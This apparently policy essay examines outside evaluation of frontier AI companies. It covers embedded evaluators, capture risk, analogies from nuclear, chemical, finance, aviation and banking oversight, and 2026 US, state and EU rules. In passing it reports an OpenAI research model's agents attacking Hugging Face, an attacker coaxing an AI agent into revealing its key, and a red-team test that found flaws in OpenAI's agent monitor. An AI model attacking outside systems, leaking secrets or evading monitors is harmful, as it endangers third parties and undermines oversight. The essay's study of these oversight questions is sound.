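Chiodo also worries that evaluators will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. "They go to staff drinks nights on Friday night and they enjoy it," he told Krywko. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were describing a risk that doesn't depend on corruption. An evaluator who likes the monitoring team may accept its explanation of a missed alert a little sooner than a stranger would.

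The METR employees at Anthropic use company equipment and a company workspace. This keeps confidential files off METR's own computers, but Anthropic could in principle see what the evaluators open, even if they were investigating whether the company was hiding something.

The case for embedding evaluators in a company is that documents don't show how people do their work. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can watch a model's training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack is an example of what documents can miss. A written incident procedure would not have shown an outside reader the gap between what security staff knew and what their leaders understood, but someone who talked to both groups might have found it.

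Chiodo himself accepts this, since he insists that auditors need access to people above all. Evaluators who question a company's staff every day will lose some distance from them, but without that contact they would remain ignorant of a good deal. Ignorance seems the bigger problem at the moment, when outsiders still know so little about how these companies use their models internally. The loss of distance is also easier to reduce. An evaluator could rotate its staff every few months, as some bank supervisors do, and have colleagues who have never worked at the company write the final verdict from the embedded team's evidence.

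### Government testers and the White House

Government testers don't risk losing a fee, but they do answer to political superiors. The American centre that found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the government might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

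The former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. But their account fits an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information and described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

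The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a seventh of what METR raised in six months. It has had no permanent head since the summer, and the director before last lost the job within days of his appointment in April. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why.

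The critics' fear is plausible, though no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. President Trump has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", so a report that a company had policed itself badly would also embarrass the White House. A well-funded centre that the president listens to might do better work than a neglected one in the Commerce Department. But outsiders can judge whether politics has affected its findings only if the centre publishes them.

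### Too few qualified people

Embedding evaluators across the industry would take more experts than the field now has. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. By that standard, a team needs experts in training data, computing clusters, security and safeguards, as well as people who can test a finished model. No one person could cover all of these areas, though a former Trump adviser has suggested giving the job to the programmer John Carmack.

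METR lists a few dozen technical staff. At six people per company, it could cover perhaps five companies if it did nothing else. Most of its projects have used far fewer people. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and published the results in October. They found several new vulnerabilities, so a small team can be useful, although two people couldn't monitor a company all year.

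The quickest way to find experts is to recruit former employees of the AI companies, who know where to look. But they may still have friends at the company, own shares in it or hope to return. A long gap between working for a company and evaluating it would reduce these conflicts, but it would also keep people out while their knowledge was still current. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer would lose less of that knowledge. Pooled money could also help by paying enough to make evaluation a career rather than a stop between jobs at AI companies.

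### Keeping the companies' secrets

The companies' worry about leaks has some basis. Both of METR's security incidents began with ordinary mistakes, according to METR (2026). In March a researcher with no access to sensitive material put an app on the internet behind a login page. The largely AI-written app had a flaw that silently switched the login off. An attacker found it and got an AI agent running there to reveal its key by asking for it.

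In May, during a sustained attack on its systems, METR exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included sensitive model data. METR took the service down, restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, and then learned of the problem from an independent security researcher. The attackers had probed the service but apparently hadn't discovered how to exploit it. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

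OpenAI's own security failures that summer were far worse. But the evaluator that made these mistakes is well funded and handles such material routinely, and newer evaluators might make more. Keeping the most sensitive files on the company's premises would remove much of this risk, but it would also give the company more control over the evaluators' work.

METR also limits what its own staff know and say. Under the confidentiality policy described in METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even confirming that they *don't* have access to a model can reveal information, and tells them not to bet on prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of.

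The policy also bars staff from commenting on AI companies based on non-public information. That protects the companies and probably makes them more willing to give METR access. But a METR employee who hears a company mislead the public can't use such information to correct it in an interview, and must wait for an official report that the company has had the chance to redact.

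## How self-policing and outside inspection worked in other industries

Other industries have tried something close to each of the AI proposals, from peer review to officials based inside the company, and some of these arrangements failed badly. Inspectors who must keep a company's secrets can still do good work. The organisation that grades American nuclear plants does not publish its grades, yet it is probably the most successful example of companies policing one another.

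### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO transformed an industry with appalling safety practices. The utilities were hostages of each other because an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

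The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and another week or two writing its report. INPO inspected each plant every two years. It had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, or roughly 15 people and $4 million for each utility. It matched industry salaries so that it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

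Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Besides embarrassment, weaker plants faced higher premiums from the utilities' mutual insurer, which could look at INPO's grades. The insurer also required every operator to belong to INPO or prove it had equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could close a plant. INPO itself has no legal authority over the utilities, as the audit office of the US Congress (GAO) pointed out in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

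INPO used this outside power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. When the owner responded inadequately, INPO sent more inspectors and letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, but even with a regulator ready to act, this had taken more than three years.

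By 2010, the industry's automatic emergency shutdowns were much rarer than in the 1980s, and its collective radiation accident rate had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO's share of the credit for this improvement is hard to measure, because every utility joined and the NRC was also tightening its rules. But the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, gives INPO a large share. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

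INPO argues that utilities would be less candid if the public could read its reports. That is plausible, but secrecy can also leave the public unaware of safety problems. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved a type of relief valve that had the wrong settings at three plants.

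### Would rival AI companies behave like utilities?

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped INPO. It has even fewer companies, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. However, most of the utilities that founded INPO were regulated monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a plant could lend its best engineer to a struggling plant in another state without losing business. AI companies do compete, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a lot of money.

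The oil industry had the same difficulty when it considered copying INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants and worry more about exposing it. The Oil & Gas Journal added that antitrust is a bigger concern for oil executives acting jointly than for regulated utilities. AI companies resemble oil companies in both respects.

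Secrets may be a bigger obstacle to sharing safety lessons than competition. Several American states later opened their electricity markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at the nuclear plants that utilities sold off. Those plants now competed, but they all sold the same product and had few secrets to keep from each other. If secrets are the bigger obstacle, AI companies could share a good deal about accidents and security, where they have few valuable secrets, and much less about training. INPO removes the plant's name before it passes on a lesson. An AI body could do the same with company names, although with so few companies, the others might guess which one was involved.

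INPO's influence over the industry may also be weakening. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others, including Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The NRC also cut one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. When self-policing works well, it becomes easier to argue for a weaker regulator, even though self-policing works partly because of the regulator.

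### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste, but it decided how much to reduce. It also graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

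In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

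Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But King and Lenox did not find in any of their analyses that joining helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have made large cuts and still fallen behind companies outside the programme.

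The programme may have done better on accidents. Up to 2001, members' plants seem to have had 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year than comparable plants outside the programme, although their toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher. A possible reason is that an explosion hurts the company that suffers it, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI companies might likewise help each other prevent theft of their models but be less thorough about harms they don't bear.

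King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes usually have some outside threat to discipline members and a clear, impartial check on compliance. Responsible Care added a check in 2005 by requiring certification by outsiders. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

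The trade association's own figures are more favorable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But it does not compare them with non-members, the comparison that made the earlier record look so poor.

Certification may have achieved little because the certifiers mainly checked management systems, and a plant can follow all its procedures and still pollute as much as before. AI audits could easily have the same problem. If an auditor only confirms that a company followed its own safety framework, the company still sets the rules, including when a risk counts as serious.

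### Stockbrokers under a federal agency

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's standards body, gets its power from federal law. The table compares it with a body AI companies could set up by contract, such as the one OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to launch without government oversight.

| | FINRA | An AI standards body without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every broker that deals with the public must join | Companies can refuse to join, or leave |
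| Rules | Bind all members once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them | Bind only companies that have agreed to them |
| Evidence | Can demand records and testimony, and punish members who refuse | Sees what members have agreed to show |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion, which can end a broker's career | Penalties in the contract, or expulsion, after which a company can still sell its models |
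| Appeals | To the SEC, then the federal courts | Whatever the contract provides |
| Antitrust law | SEC supervision gives its rules considerable protection | No special protection |

In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. After Bear Stearns and others misjudged how badly a fall in house prices would hurt them, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008.

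Mandatory oversight by FINRA has not ended misconduct among brokers, though. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of American financial advisers and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Since FINRA oversees nearly all brokers, the study can't show how much worse they would behave without it. One advantage of the system is that FINRA publishes these records, so outsiders can count the repeat offenders.

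FINRA has also missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's investment scheme years earlier, but had held back partly because they doubted they had authority over his certificates of deposit. An AI standards body with authority only over models at release might also hold back when warned about a model that a company uses internally.

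FINRA can also risk offending almost any member firm because it has more than 3,000 of them, but an AI body with five members could not take that risk.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some engineers at aircraft companies approve designs on its behalf, because it can't hire enough experts. In 2011, the oil spill commission praised this as an example of government and industry "sharing" experts. The commission had some reason to do so, since major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

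The FAA used to appoint and supervise these engineers individually. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose and managed the people in it, while the FAA oversaw the unit as a whole. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings.

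The House Transportation Committee's investigation found that key FAA officials did not know Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, which he considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

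After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came within five months of the first. Congress later required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with that work.

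Self-testing at an AI company depends even more on the maker's staff, since they have no legal duty to an outside agency. The main lesson for embedded evaluators is that it matters who employs them. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic but is paid by METR can report a bad test without risking a career at Anthropic. Still, METR would have to learn of the test, and as the change to MCAS showed, a system may become more dangerous after the reviewers have looked at it.

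### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether competition made testers more lenient.

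Garages that tested cars were more lenient when they had competitors nearby. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, even for similar cars in the same area. About 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times that effect. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

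New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no competitors nearby, they were stricter than established garages, but each extra competitor raised their pass rate about four times as much as it raised established garages' rate. By the fifth competitor, they were more lenient. Most were struggling to stay open, since about three quarters closed within two years. New AI evaluators may be under similar pressure if their survival depends on a few large contracts.

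The test's design also affected how easily mechanics could cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this resets several indicators that take time to recover. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so newer cars were harder to pass dishonestly. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

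New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010 and took away 66 licences, yet the data still showed lenient testing. Stricter limits may not help much if testers can adjust the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed.

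These findings are a warning about the market of third-party auditors that Hassabis would encourage, where a company could shop for a lenient one. AI evaluators have much more discretion than mechanics, since a different set-up can turn a high score for cheating into a low one. But an evaluator like METR depends on a public reputation for rigour, whereas a garage's reputation matters little to anyone except its customers. The garages without customers suggest that a simpler remedy is to stop a tester's income from depending on repeat business from the company it tests.

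### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites the American practice of stationing government supervisors in the largest banks as a precedent. By law, these supervisors can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour, fine it or remove its managers. These powers are much stronger than those any AI company has offered its evaluators.

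There is good evidence that supervision makes banks safer. In 1983 a federal regulator of savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left rather than move. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that savings banks in that district then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and that more of them failed. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied banks that received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district. These banks had less risky loans than similar banks that were not among the largest in their district, and were no less profitable. Both studies compare banks that received different amounts of supervision, but neither isolates the effect of stationing supervisors inside a bank.

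Outside inspectors can also defer to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person he interviewed had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

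Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In some of them, her colleagues discussed a deal that troubled them, then raised it with the bank only timidly. Segarra said the Fed fired her for refusing to soften her finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied this, and a court threw out her lawsuit, so the recordings are better evidence of how supervisors dealt with the bank than of why she lost her job.

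Even dozens of resident examiners can miss a large problem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio out of some reports to its regulator, and that examiners had not followed up on routine reports from the bank showing that the office had broken its risk limits.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw many of its problems before it collapsed in March 2023. At the time of the collapse, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix the problems.

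Banking therefore supports Amodei's case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, although access doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what they find. Bank supervisors must keep their findings confidential, so they may never have to explain publicly why they went easy on a bank. Amodei's evaluators would have an advantage because publishing their findings would put their reputations at risk. Redactions would reduce that advantage, and the evaluators couldn't order a company to act if it ignored them.

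### What the better arrangements had in common

Every member of the nuclear industry's self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could stop it from operating. No outside body had that power over members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. King and Lenox draw the same contrast, and borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A regulator may need to act on such a threat only occasionally, since a single shutdown at Peach Bottom gave INPO influence for decades.

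Offshore drilling is a useful comparison because many of the same companies work under different regulators. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. Britain and Norway required each operator to show that it had a complete system for managing safety. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute had resisted a similar rule for years. The companies' expertise was largely the same in both regions, so it can't explain the gap, though other regional differences may explain part of it.

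The institute also wrote many of the industry's safety standards, which the US government then adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards had become the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The commission blamed the institute's role as the industry's chief lobbyist. An AI standards body would face the same conflict of interest if it also lobbied the US government for AI companies.

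The arrangements that worked also made it hard to choose a more lenient inspector. A nuclear operator could not easily leave INPO without losing its insurance, and a broker can't leave FINRA and keep its customers. By contrast, a New York driver could go to another garage for an easier inspection, and factories in Gujarat could choose their auditors until researchers assigned them at random.

Inspectors also did better when they examined the hazard itself as well as the procedures around it. The NRC learned this at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where its inspectors reviewed management controls in the summer of 1984 and did not detect the potential for the serious equipment failures that followed. The NRC replaced those reviews with inspections that each checked a single safety system, from its design to its testing. An AI evaluator could, for example, attack the system that monitors a company's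 own agents as well as read the policy on how staff should use it.

Outside inspectors mostly failed after they already had evidence of a problem. The FAA had an estimate of future crashes, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had their 31 warnings, and JPMorgan's examiners had reports of broken risk limits. In each case officials had the legal power to act, but the company had reasons to delay and no deadline forced officials to decide. OpenAI's security staff were in a similar position in June 2026, when they traced a suspicious scan to the company's agents and let the test continue. An embedded evaluator's warning would be harder to ignore if a named person outside the company had to answer it in writing within a few days, and if the risky activity stopped until then.

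## What laws and signed agreements require

As of early December 2026, no American law requires AI companies to give outside evaluators access, or requires anyone to act on what the evaluators find. The largest American developers have instead promised the White House that they will hire auditors. California requires them to publish their safety plans, and New York soon will too. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests.

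### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name follows an order issued the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The company signatories were Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

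webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems
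- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise might still face a claim for deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be the obvious agency to bring that claim, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he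 listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's remark as a declaration that the job was done.

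### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced this task force two months earlier, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is one of its vice chairs. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

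*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has committed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

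Oddly, the auditors will arrive a month before the companies must have in place the standards to be audited. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be auditing standards based partly on its own advice.

The accord also says very little about the auditors:

The auditor must be independent, but the text has no rule on whether the auditor may also sell the company other services, or whether the company may replace the auditor after a bad report. Anthropic could presumably choose either METR, which takes no money from AI companies, or Accenture, which Anthropic pays.

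An auditor needs access to logs and incident reports to judge whether controls are "operating as intended." But a company could provide only written policies and still say it had kept its promise.

The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The accord does not require the company to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the government, although the stated purpose is partly to give the public confidence.

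The strength of the board committee will vary by company. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who displeased him could lose their seats.

The accord could still do some good. A team responsible for getting problems fixed that reports to the board might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. But the accord sets no deadline for fixes and doesn't require a company to stop the risky activity in the meantime.

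### Federal orders and bills

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government early access to advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the period is 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and that operators of some critical infrastructure would also get access. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. According to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), it also sets up classified benchmarks for AI models and a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity.

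Thirty days gives a power company or a bank some time to repair weaknesses that a new model could exploit. It is also longer than the week or two that Musk would give rivals. But a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and the public cannot see classified results. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked the administration in September to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could see it while writing legislation. The letter reasonably argues that the public needs to oversee the government's reviews as well as the companies.

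The government has one way to stop a model, as it showed in June with its export-control order against Anthropic. But Congress did not design export controls for judging whether a model is safe.

Congress has not made reviews of frontier models mandatory. On the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have done so. The FRONTIER bill, which OpenAI backs, is not law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report from the House's AI task force.

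Supporters of mandatory checks disagree about whether a failed check should stop a model. OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals eight days apart in June. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, though it also warns against heavy-handed powers. ARI's blueprint would require the government to go to court to halt a model's development or use.

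A court would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a judge would need time to understand the evidence, and a model already running inside a company could do harm in the meantime. An agency could act faster if it had the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says policymakers have yet to build most of what OpenAI's plan would need, including organisations able to do the assessments. Anthropic's plan has much the same problem.

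### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. Catastrophic risk means roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent third-party evaluators were involved.

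The law does not require outside testing, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had tested its model. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 does more to address developers' internal use of their own models, which is the hardest use for outsiders to see. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts.

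The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so the state can enforce what was a voluntary promise. It doesn't require an outside auditor to check compliance, so the state's attorney general would most likely have to learn of a violation from an employee. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the publicity would probably hurt a company like that more than the fine.

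### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

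As amended, the act requires the same kind of published framework as SB 53 and has the same revenue threshold. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it requires a company to explain its use of outside evaluators but does not require it to use any.

New York adds an office inside its Department of Financial Services to oversee the large developers and publish a yearly report. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies. The office could become the closest American equivalent to the bank supervisors that Amodei admires, but the act does not place the office's staff inside AI companies.

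### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that combines outside testing with a regulator that can take a frontier model off the market. It requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained using more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and to reduce the risks. The act doesn't specify how, but a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply.

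The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds Meta, which has to show by other means that it meets the requirements.

Companies that follow the safety chapter must test a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test it, with two exemptions. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it has searched properly for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

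The second exemption could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce. A company that asked for unusual expertise at short notice might well find nobody. But it would have to explain why to the EU's AI Office, which receives a report on each model along with any reports from the outside evaluators. An official who knew the field could ask why METR or a government institute was not suitable.

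After releasing a model, companies that sign the code must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Slater's team did not have that last version, and safeguards blocked some of its audits. Signatories also promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith. The public gets much less information, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

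Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's authority over a model that a company uses only internally in the United States is much less certain.

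### Amodei's November principles

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the main terms.

Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed third parties would test the models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". A much stronger new model could not be used to help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes this limit as a set of capability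 thresholds that would block a model if its safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities.

The largest change from September is that the government could now block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei's embedded evaluators could originally only verify and report. The power over internal models would cover the period in which OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face, since the company never intended to release that model. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking decisions so that they aren't arbitrary and secretive, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to ask for one after the export-control order.

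He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a significantly better model every 120 days and uses the best model it is allowed to use to help build the next one. During the wait, it would have to use the older model. With a 60-day wait, it could use the newest model for half of the cycle, compared with a quarter for a 90-day wait and 88% for a 14-day wait.

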